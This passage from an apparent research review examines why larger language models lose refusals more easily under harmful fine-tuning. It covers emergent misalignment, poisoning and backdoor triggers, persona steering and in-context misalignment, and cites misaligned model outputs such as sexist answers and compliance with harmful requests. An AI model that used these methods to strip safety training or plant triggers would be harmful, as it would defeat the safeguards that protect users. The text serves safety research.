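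| Model | Examples | Difference from base | Difference from post-trained | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large change | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medium change | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large change | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medium change | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The examples that did more damage also left the models closer to their base versions. This is the better evidence for a return to pretraining, but the return was partial, since the damaged Llama model was still much more like its original post-trained version than its base model. The examples that called for large changes were also mostly questions with very short answers, so some of the movement toward the base models may reflect a loss of the chat model's wordy style rather than a loss of safety.

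Other results don't fit a simple return to pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein found that fine-tuning on insecure code could misalign even base models, which have no post-training to lose. In *TamperBench*, post-trained Llama models became more harmful after attacks than their base versions did. Even a model that behaves like its base model may not have returned to its earlier state. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed that training until the models' scores matched their original ones, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time relearned faster, so some effect of that training had survived.

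None of these studies compares models of different sizes within the same family. Bach and colleagues' measurements would be easy to repeat on models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If elasticity grows with size, larger models should end up closer to their base models after losing the same amount of safety.

### When pretraining favors safe behavior

If pretraining made good behavior likely, a stronger prior should make larger models harder to corrupt and quicker to recover. Huang and colleagues found a similar recovery in models of ordinary size. After they trained base models on misaligned answers, a few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of the misalignment.

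The most direct way to test this is to change the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Other researchers have usually needed a few hundred steps or fewer to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

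Elasticity would predict this, since fine-tuning cannot return a model to something it never learned. But this result concerns knowledge, and refusing takes no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests.

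Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead varied the tendencies that models learn in pretraining. They pretrained models of the same size with different amounts of text about AI systems and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned choice. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding stories in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the data, reduced this to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model trained on the added stories 9%.

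Pretraining can therefore create a good tendency that lasts through post-training, but that tendency did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues trained all their models on narrow sets of bad advice, those pretrained on the good stories became broadly misaligned about as often as the others. This is evidence against the idea that emergent misalignment is a return to the base model, because models with better-behaved base versions should then have become less misaligned. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the questions that revealed this misalignment were open-ended and different from the scenarios on which the base models had differed.

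The same experiments are evidence against the theorem's focus on volume, because timing evidently matters too. Models that saw the good stories only in the last 1% of pretraining chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models that saw about ten times as many stories throughout pretraining. The effects of late additions may not survive every kind of later training, though. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which reviews work on adding such documents between pretraining and post-training, reports that the effects survived reinforcement learning in one study and tended to disappear after training for reasoning in another.

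Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing model sizes in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents, either throughout pretraining or only at its end. They did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. On moral dilemmas outside the training data, inserting the reflections throughout pretraining reduced the rate of risky choices more than inserting them only at the end, by about 4 percentage points in the smaller model and 19 points in the larger one.

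This apparent growth with scale in a pretraining prior that favors good behavior could be due entirely to the data, which grew fivefold while the number of parameters less than doubled. Resistance to prompts that try to get around refusals showed no such growth, and starting late worked at least as well there at both scales.

Minder and colleagues then trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The models with early reflections kept their lead on moral dilemmas, but every model lost much of its ability to refuse. The success rate for one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. Values from pretraining survived the chemistry training, while much of the refusal behavior from post-training did not. This fits elasticity, but the study compares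 the two scales only before this further training. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows how the loss of safety after fine-tuning depends on model size.

### Return versus novelty

Larger models should need fewer examples than smaller ones to return to what their base models did, whether they revert more strongly (elasticity) or learn more from each example (sample efficiency). The two explanations differ on behavior that was never likely in the base models, which larger models should learn from fewer examples only if they are more sample-efficient.

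Bowen and colleagues' results slightly favor elasticity. The size trend was stronger for Harmful QA, where models return to complying, than for Code Backdoor, where they learn an unusual rule about dates. After five epochs, the difference between the two trends is about 1.5 times its standard error, assuming independent errors, so it could easily be chance. Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed as many documents as smaller ones to learn to write gibberish after a trigger, which also points towards elasticity. In other experiments, larger models were better at learning to treat "James Bond" as a positive phrase and to favor particular public figures. Neither behavior looks like a return to pretraining, so these results point towards sample efficiency.

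A fairer test would teach both kinds of lesson to the same models. Researchers could take base models of several sizes from one family and train them to refuse harmful requests equally often. They would then fine-tune one copy of each model to comply, as its base version did, and another to answer every harmful request with a soup recipe, which neither the base model nor the refusal-trained model would do. Both lessons replace the same refusals. The researchers would count the examples each copy needs before it gives the new kind of answer to half of the held-out requests. The numbers below are invented to show the two predictions.

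| Explanation | Complying: small model | Complying: large model | Recipes: small model | Recipes: large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Sample efficiency | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |

Recipes will probably take longer to learn at every size because they start out less likely. The test is whether the ratio between the two lessons changes with size, as it does in the first row, from 2 to 4, but not in the second. The researchers would have to check that the starting probability of a recipe doesn't itself depend on size. They should also record what the models do halfway through the recipe training. If larger models revert more strongly, they should comply with the harmful request more often at that point than smaller models do, even though no example taught them to.

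The recipe test leaves open the possibility that larger models return to complying faster because they represent compliance better, not because pretraining made it likely. Changing the prior would separate the two explanations. Researchers could briefly continue pretraining two copies of each base model, one on stories in which AI systems refuse harmful requests and the other on stories in which they comply. Tice and colleagues' success with additions in the last 1% of training suggests that this would not require pretraining from scratch. All copies would then receive the same safety training and the same harmful examples. If elasticity explains the size trend, larger models should lose their refusals faster than smaller ones after the stories of compliance, and more slowly after the stories of refusal. If sample efficiency explains it, larger models should lose them faster in both cases.

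## Testing whether larger models have more distinct characters to switch between

In the elasticity explanation, a model returns to one overall tendency it learned in pretraining. In the persona explanation, a model learns many characters in pretraining, post-training selects one, and fine-tuning can replace it with another. There is fairly strong evidence that models represent such characters internally, but only weak evidence that larger models represent them more distinctly. Nobody seems to have tested whether having more distinct characters makes larger models' refusals easier to remove.

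### How a few examples could change the character

With their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues predict that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. In one case they cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names then said that the United States has 38 states. The only link between the two is that a person who uses the old names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

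Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter version, in which fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on new evidence. They think it is somewhat too strong, but it shows how a switch could happen quickly. Suppose a model starts with some odds that the Assistant is a decent character and not a harmful one, and that a harmful character would be r times as likely to give each training answer. After n examples,

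odds = starting odds / rⁿ

If the odds start at a million to one and r is 2, about 20 examples make the two characters equally likely. If r is 4, about 10 examples are enough.

If larger models represent characters more distinctly, each example should favor one character over another more strongly, so r should be higher. Marks and colleagues do not claim this, and they list the effect of model scale as a topic for future work. Their account could therefore be right even if this claim about size is false.

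One reason to doubt this is that a higher r would also have made each example of the original safety training count for more, so the larger model would start fine-tuning with higher odds on the safe character. As with the sample-efficiency explanation, a size trend appears only if safety training stops at about the same level in every model.

Having more characters could also limit the damage from fine-tuning. A small model might represent only a good assistant and a villain, while a large one might also represent a careless programmer who is otherwise decent. Training on insecure code could then make the small model malicious but the large one only careless.

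### Finding characters inside a model

The best-known evidence from inside a model comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data to break the model's internal state into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers.

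Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one by adding it to the model's internal state as it wrote. Ten features had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned versions. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

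The toxic persona feature can reveal a change in the model before its behavior does. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This sensitivity would be useful in poisoning experiments like Bowen and colleagues', where the harmful share is small.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only 20% of the features the researchers had picked out as promising could cause any misalignment.

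These features seem to come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) studied persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B. A persona vector is the model's average internal state when it expresses a trait, such as being evil, minus its average state when it expresses the opposite. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they could still steer the finished chat model. The vector for evil was nearly at full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

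If a model with seven billion parameters can represent an evil character so early in its training, even quite small models probably have one. Turner and colleagues explored emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, according to Wang and colleagues. Larger models are therefore unlikely to be more vulnerable just because only they have an evil character to switch to. If personas explain the size trend, the more likely reason is that larger models switch more easily.

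### Is the switch a small change?

Turner and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a character the model already represents, since training so few numbers could hardly build one from scratch.

However, a small change can also teach a model a skill that has nothing to do with character. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large could learn to recognize paraphrases by adjusting 207 numbers, which is not a change of persona. The small adapter shows that the model already had most of what it needed, which the sample-efficiency explanation also assumes.

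According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. The persona explanation can explain why. To give bad medical advice and stay decent otherwise, a model has to learn both the bad behavior and its boundary, whereas a generally malicious character needs no boundary. Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a training schedule that gave better alignment at the same loss is consistent with this argument. Testing the claim about size requires measuring, at several model sizes, how much easier the broad solution is to learn than the narrow one. A wider gap in larger models would support the claim.

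A quick reversal might also suggest that the model had switched characters, because a few examples seem unlikely to rebuild an Assistant that fine-tuning had destroyed. When Wang and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. With 120 examples of correct health advice instead, it fell to 0.5%.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples also seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Comparisons of how fast models of different sizes recover should therefore use good and bad answers of matched length.

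### Do larger models separate characters better?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) produced the most detailed map of characters. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal state for each role. They then looked for the main directions in which these states differed. In all three models, the most important direction ran from fantastical characters to Assistant-like ones, with the Assistant itself near the Assistant-like end.

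*Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists how many directions each model needed to account for 70% of the differences between roles:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 | 32 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 19 |

This is weak evidence that the number of directions grows with model size, because each model comes from a different family, and Qwen needed twice as many directions as Gemma although it is only 19% larger. More directions also don't necessarily mean that switching characters takes less training. That depends on how far the Assistant is from a harmful character and how easily training moves the model between them, neither of which the count measures.

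Two studies compare sizes within a series, but both measure behavior. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 characters. Their "susceptibility" score measures how much the average answers differ between characters. It rose by 0.056 for each step up in size within a series, with a standard error of 0.035 (p = 0.15). This increase is small compared with the scores themselves, which ranged from 0.66 to 1.04, and could easily be chance. Also, one of the seven series, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, consists of different versions rather than different sizes.

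*Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) found a much larger difference on a narrower task. Two Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text, predicted where a person would look on a web page. The share of viewing time that the 32-billion-parameter model predicted for the sports section was 0.296 higher when the prompt described someone passionate about sports than when it described someone averse to sports. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.076.

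But the smaller model seems to have contained more information about these people than its predictions reflected. When it wrote a note about what the person would look at before predicting, the difference grew by 0.288, enough to match the larger model without a note. The larger model may simply have been better at applying the prompt, in which case the result would be weak evidence about how distinctly either model represents people.

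No published study seems to measure how distinctly models of different sizes from the same family represent characters internally. It would not be hard to do. Researchers could give every model the same passages spoken by two characters, such as a helpful assistant and a manipulative one, and calculate

D = distance between the average states / spread within each character

where the spread is measured along the line between the two averages. Dividing by the spread matters because larger models have wider internal states, so raw distances are not comparable. If the distance is 6 and the spread is 3 in a small model, D is 2. If they are 10 and 2.5 in a large one, D is 4, and the large model separates the characters twice as well. The researchers should find the line on one set of passages and calculate D on another, because with thousands of dimensions they could separate almost any two small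 sets of text by chance.

Using the same passages for every model would also keep the larger models' better acting from affecting the result. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave the base version of Gemma 2 text written by its chat version. They found that the main directions were nearly identical in the two versions, and they take this as a sign that the directions come from pretraining. But the shared text may have made the versions look more alike than they are.

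### Changed character or damaged characters?

Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to play characters. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and had them answer the moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time. That rose to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question several times in the same role.

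To look for damage inside Qwen3-235B, they calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the differences between characters:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while two with variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. If fine-tuning pushed every character the same distance towards evil, the ratio would not change. The ratio in the final layer fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code and by about 3.5% after training on secure code.

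This is evidence against a pure switch, but it isn't strong, because the difference between the two copies averaged only about half a percentage point across all 94 layers and there was only one training run of each kind. Both copies also lost about half of their coherence score on open-ended questions, so the fine-tuning did a lot of general damage. Costa and Vicente say a switch and a collapse can happen together.

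In their results, the susceptibility score rose by an average of 70% after training on insecure code, because more extreme answers make characters look more different. A higher score can therefore mean that a model plays its characters more crudely, which makes the score's slight rise with model size in the earlier study even harder to interpret.

Asking fine-tuned models to play other characters would help distinguish a switch from a collapse. If fine-tuning changed only the Assistant, a model told to play a tour guide or a librarian should answer much as it did before fine-tuning. If larger models are more vulnerable because they switch more easily, their other characters should survive at least as well as those of smaller models when the Assistant has changed by the same amount in both.

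### Does misalignment depend on the question?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on bad advice or insecure code and tested them on 822 prompts from real chats. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal state was from its average state on the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

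A complete change of character shouldn't produce this pattern, because an evil character would behave badly on every subject. Li and colleagues therefore compared the fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The average correlation for the prompted models was only −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another, so it is hard to say what correlation a change of character normally produces.

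The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, keeping the content the same, it caused much less misalignment. Across their comparisons, the coding format was on average about half as effective as the advice format at causing misalignment. This fits the persona explanation if a character's faults are less obvious in code, but the explanation didn't predict it.

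The most direct challenge is to the claim that misaligned models share an internal direction. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code models was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from it reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

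This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature was active in all their misaligned models. The two results may be compatible, because Li and colleagues' directions combine everything that differs between misaligned and aligned answers, while a sparse autoencoder is designed to separate the parts. Wang and colleagues also found that each dataset activated a different mixture of features, and that the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual. Fine-tuning therefore seems to bring out a mixture of characters that depends on the data and the question, rather than switch a model from good to evil.

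The more modest version is easier to defend, but it makes weaker predictions about size. Larger models may distinguish more sharply between situations as well as between characters. If so, a large model might give bad medical advice but behave well on other topics, while a small one behaves worse on every topic. Repeating Li and colleagues' analysis on several sizes from one model family would show whether misalignment fades faster in larger models as prompts move further from the fine-tuning topic.

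### Traits that nobody trained

The persona explanation makes one distinctive prediction. If larger models switch character more easily, traits that were not part of the training should change more in larger models, even when all the models have learned the trained behavior equally well.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closest to testing this. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on that topic and on others. The two rates followed roughly this line:

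Φ⁻¹(rate on other topic) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other topic about 31% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the rate on the other topic would be about 54%.

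For each pair of topics, the models fell on approximately the same line, whatever their family or size. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. This is consistent with some models simply learning more than others. If larger models switched character more easily, they should lie above the line.

The result is only mild evidence against an effect of size. The only two models from the same series were Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and a twofold difference in size may be too small to matter. There were also exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, whose β for medical advice after training on extreme sports was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models. The researchers also trained models to give sycophantic answers, but they tested only whether each trait spread from one topic to another, not whether a model trained to give unsafe advice also developed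 a different trait, such as being more deceitful.

A fuller test would use one model family with sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers would train the models until all of them gave bad medical advice equally often on new questions, then measure traits that usually go with malice, such as cruelty and deceit, and traits that don't, such as formality. The persona explanation predicts that cruelty and deceit will rise more in the larger models and that formality will not. If formality changed just as much, general damage would be a better explanation.

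The researchers would have to train the same fraction of layers, at the same relative depth, in each model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behavior spread less to other topics when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. Three layers are a larger fraction of a small model than of a large one, so training a fixed number of layers could make an effect of which layers were trained look like an effect of model size.

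Larger models are also better at playing characters once they have switched, so a test of switching has to correct for this. Suppose that in the bird-name experiment, training on archaic names leads a small model to give outdated answers to 20% of other questions and a large one to 45%. If the original models give outdated answers 40% and 90% of the time when prompted to play someone from the nineteenth century, each fine-tuned model does so half as often as its prompted original. The large model's higher rate after training is then explained by its skill at playing the character, not by switching more easily.

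### Measuring the cost of a switch directly

All these tests involve training, so differences in how fast models learn can affect them. Steering avoids the problem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steer a model by changing its internal state h to

h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ is its length, μ is the typical size of the model's internal state, and c is the strength of the push. Because c is a fraction of the typical size, researchers can compare it between models.

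For each model size in a family, researchers could find the smallest push, c, that makes a chat model comply with half of a set of harmful requests while its answers remain coherent. If larger models need a smaller push, they switch characters more easily. The sample-efficiency explanation makes no prediction here, because the model isn't learning. Pushes in random directions would show whether larger models are just more sensitive to any disturbance.

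This test would also connect personas to refusals, which most of the evidence so far does not. GPT-4o still refused nearly all harmful requests after fine-tuning on insecure code had made it misaligned, so a model that takes on a worse character doesn't necessarily stop refusing. Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version. But their toxic persona feature responds strongly to prompts that try to get around refusals by giving the model a role to play.

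Even if larger models switch characters more easily, harmful fine-tuning may remove their refusals in another way. Lu and colleagues developed a method that can test this, activation capping, which keeps a model's internal state within its normal range along the direction that marks the Assistant. In their experiments, it reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable. Researchers could apply it to models of several sizes that had learned the same harmful examples equally well. If switching character causes the size trend, capping should restore more refusals in the larger models and shrink the difference between sizes. If it restores few refusals at any size, the models are probably still acting as the Assistant when they comply.

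## Testing whether larger models infer what the fine-tuner wants

A model might also stop refusing because its training examples suggest that someone wants it to comply. According to this intent-inference explanation, larger models are better at inferring the purpose behind the examples, so they should lose more safety behavior than smaller models when that purpose seems harmful, and less when it seems innocent. Experiments show that identical answers can have very different effects depending on the prompts paired with them, but they don't yet show that this difference grows with model size.

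### How examples could reveal a purpose

Fine-tuning makes the target answers more likely, a few examples at a time, by strengthening whatever in the model already favored them. Suppose a user asks for a login page and the target answer contains a hidden security flaw. A tendency to harm users would make that answer more likely, so training strengthens that tendency. If the user instead asks for flawed code to show a class, ordinary helpfulness already makes the answer likely, so training does less to strengthen any harmful tendency. The outcome resembles an inference about the fine-tuner's purpose, whether or not the model represents a fine-tuner at all.

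As in the persona explanation, each example multiplies the odds by a factor r, but here the odds are that the author wants a harmful assistant. A small model that seldom detects the flaws might have an r of 1.02, so 50 examples multiply the odds by 2.7. A larger model that detects more flaws might have an r of 1.1, so the same 50 examples multiply the odds by 117. When the prompts contain open requests for flawed code, r is close to 1 for both models and the odds hardly change.

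By the same reasoning, size should matter less when the harm is blatant, because even a small model can recognize instructions for a crime. Bowen and colleagues found a stronger size trend for blatantly harmful answers than for subtle code flaws, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction because the two datasets differ in many other ways.

In the persona explanation, fine-tuning data is evidence about the Assistant's character rather than about what the author wants. These can differ. Someone who writes a villain's lines for a play wants only a convincing villain in the play. In most fine-tuning data they coincide, because an author who wants the Assistant to give harmful answers in effect wants it to have a bad character.

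Researchers could test the persona explanation against intent inference by adding a note before each conversation, outside the dialogue, and leaving the conversation itself unchanged. One version of the note would state that a safety team wrote the conversations to train a detector, and the other that a criminal group wrote them to train a model that would help the group commit crimes. The persona explanation predicts about the same damage to safety behavior with either note, because the Assistant behaves identically in both versions, while intent inference predicts more damage with the second.

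### The same code, requested for a class

The main evidence for intent inference is a control experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which introduced emergent misalignment. They paired the same 6,000 pieces of insecure code with two sets of prompts. In one set, users ask for ordinary programming help and receive code with undisclosed flaws. In the other, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Only the first set made models broadly misaligned. The researchers hypothesized that the second set gives a model no reason to assume malice.

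Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with a harder test in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the legitimate requests, asked each copy each of eight open-ended questions 100 times, and removed answers that were incoherent or contained code. Misalignment was close to zero when the questions were in their normal form. Chua and colleagues found a rate of 48% in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code without the legitimate requests, according to the peer reviews of the original paper, published as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

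Dubiński and colleagues then wrapped each question in text resembling the training prompts. The wrapper included a mention of preparing materials for a class, a statement that the answer would contain no intentional errors, and a closing declaration of legitimate purpose. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. One copy answered a wrapped question about gender roles by saying that women belong in the kitchen. With the same wrapper, the rate stayed near zero for copies trained on secure code, so the wrapper alone doesn't cause the effect.

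This result counts against the simplest form of intent inference. If GPT-4.1 had learned that its trainer had an innocent purpose, a reminder of that purpose should not make it give sexist answers. It seems to have learned some broad misbehavior after all, which appears when prompts resemble those it saw in training. An anonymous referee had similarly argued that the model may respond to dominant, benign cues in the prompts without perceiving anyone's intent. In reply, the researchers pointed out that subtly bad advice causes slightly more misalignment than obviously bad advice, which crude cues alone would not explain.

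GPT-4o showed almost none of this hidden misalignment, with 0.3% misaligned answers under the wrapper and 0.4% when the question came inside a code template. If GPT-4.1 infers the fine-tuner's intentions better, the legitimate requests should have left it with less misalignment than GPT-4o, but it showed more. GPT-4.1 is also more prone to misalignment from insecure code in general, so a fair comparison needs the rate under the same wrapper for copies of both models trained without the legitimate requests.

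### Can small models recognize malice?

In a supplementary note, Betley and colleagues report more emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini, very little in GPT-3.5, and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. They also cite two studies that found more of it in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. They think the best current explanation is that models infer a malicious intention behind the data and generalize it. They argue that such reasoning would be "extremely surprising in weak models", so they regard it as an ability that appears with scale.

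Intent inference would produce a size trend, but so could sample efficiency and the persona explanation. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, which also differ in their training. In their reply to the referees, the researchers also say that Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in every model they tested, the smallest of which had half a billion parameters, and that the rate rose with size in every family except Gemma. Either a very small model can make a crude version of the inference, or misalignment can arise without it.

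In the same reply, the researchers reject a referee's claim that the model simply infers a hidden objective. They write that the misbehavior is too varied to serve any goal and looks more like the traits of a toxic persona. They favor intent inference in their note but personas in their reply, which shows how easily the two explanations can be confused.

A small experiment could test whether weak models miss the malice in the training data. Before fine-tuning, researchers could show the model of each size a sample of the training examples and ask whether the author meant harm. If small models resist misalignment because they miss the malice, their answers should be no better than chance at the sizes where misalignment is near zero. If they recognize the malice easily and still stay aligned after training, their resistance has another cause.

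### Sixteen examples and no training

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, produced broad misalignment without changing any weights. They gave models prompts containing 16 examples of bad medical, financial or sports advice, followed by an unrelated question. A second experiment replaced the harmful advice with common false beliefs, such as the claim that red angers bulls. GPT-4o judged the answers to up to 48 questions, with three runs for the advice and ten for the false beliefs. Without any examples, the only answer judged misaligned was one from Gemini 3 Pro about keeping a neighbor off a lawn, which suggested unfriendly but legal methods.

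The table shows the nine comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. Afonin and colleagues called a comparison a tie when the two models' 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

| Examples | Smaller model | Larger model | More misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | Gemini 3 Pro, 21.4% | Larger |
| Bad advice | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.9% | Tie |
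| Bad advice | Grok 4.1 Fast, 6.4% | Grok 4, 6.4% | Tie |
| Bad advice | Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct, 0% | Qwen3 Max, 1.1% | Larger |
| Bad advice | Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, 0% | Qwen3 Max, 1.1% | Larger |
| False beliefs | Gemini 3 Flash, 15.9% | Gemini 3 Pro, 24.2% | Larger |
| False beliefs | Grok 4.1 Fast, 4.5% | Grok 4, 7.7% | Tie |
| False beliefs | Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct, 0% | Qwen3 Max, 1.3% | Larger |
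| False beliefs | Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, 4.5% | Qwen3 Max, 1.3% | Smaller |

The evidence that larger models do worse is weak, although the larger model did worse in five comparisons and better in one. Three of the five compare Qwen3 Max, which gave misaligned answers about 1% of the time, with a model that gave none, and the method gives a rate of zero a confidence interval with no width. In the false-belief test, a model with a true rate of 0.6% could give no misaligned answers in 480 attempts, and 0.6% is within Qwen3 Max's interval, which starts at 0.3%. The comparison in which the larger model did better is also uncertain, because the paper gives the Thinking model's rate as 4.5% in one place and 3.4% in another. Gemini 3 is the only clear case, and Google has not published the sizes of its models.

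Even so, the experiment can help distinguish between the explanations, because sample efficiency and elasticity, in the forms researchers have mostly tested, describe changes to a model's weights and cannot operate when the weights stay fixed. If examples in a prompt also mislead larger models more easily than smaller ones, part of the size trend may come from how models interpret examples.

Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between being safe and following the context. To test this, they began the false-belief prompts with an instruction to prioritize one or the other.

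| Model | No instruction | Prioritize safety | Prioritize context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro could evidently still give safe answers, and a few words about what the user wanted greatly changed how often it did. Some of its written reasoning mentions the user's purpose. For example, before it told a novice diver that nothing bad would happen, it wrote that the user was "clearly setting up a test" of its willingness to endorse misinformation. Afonin and colleagues analyzed 264 reasoning traces and found that 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness.

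Better learning from context could explain all of this, even if the models infer nothing about purpose. The prompt is a list of questions and answers with the last answer left blank. A model that is good at continuing patterns will continue this one, and larger models are generally better at that. The instructions don't help distinguish the two explanations, because telling a model to prioritize context also tells it to continue the pattern.

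Changing the stated source of the examples would be more informative. Researchers could introduce the same 16 wrong answers either as entries from a quiz on popular misconceptions or as replies from a company's best adviser. A model that only continues patterns should misbehave about equally often with either introduction. The test requires no training, so researchers could run it on every size in a model family without worrying about learning rates.

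Examples in a prompt work differently from fine-tuning in one respect. Prompts with 64 examples of insecure code had no effect on any of the four models that Afonin and colleagues tested, and Betley and colleagues had earlier found no effect on GPT-4o with up to 256. If reading the code were enough to infer malice, some of these models should have inferred it. The difference in format between the code examples and the ordinary questions that followed may have prevented this. Qwen3 Max, for example, answered a request for help with a hangover by writing code for a web application.

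### Telling the model to expect bad answers

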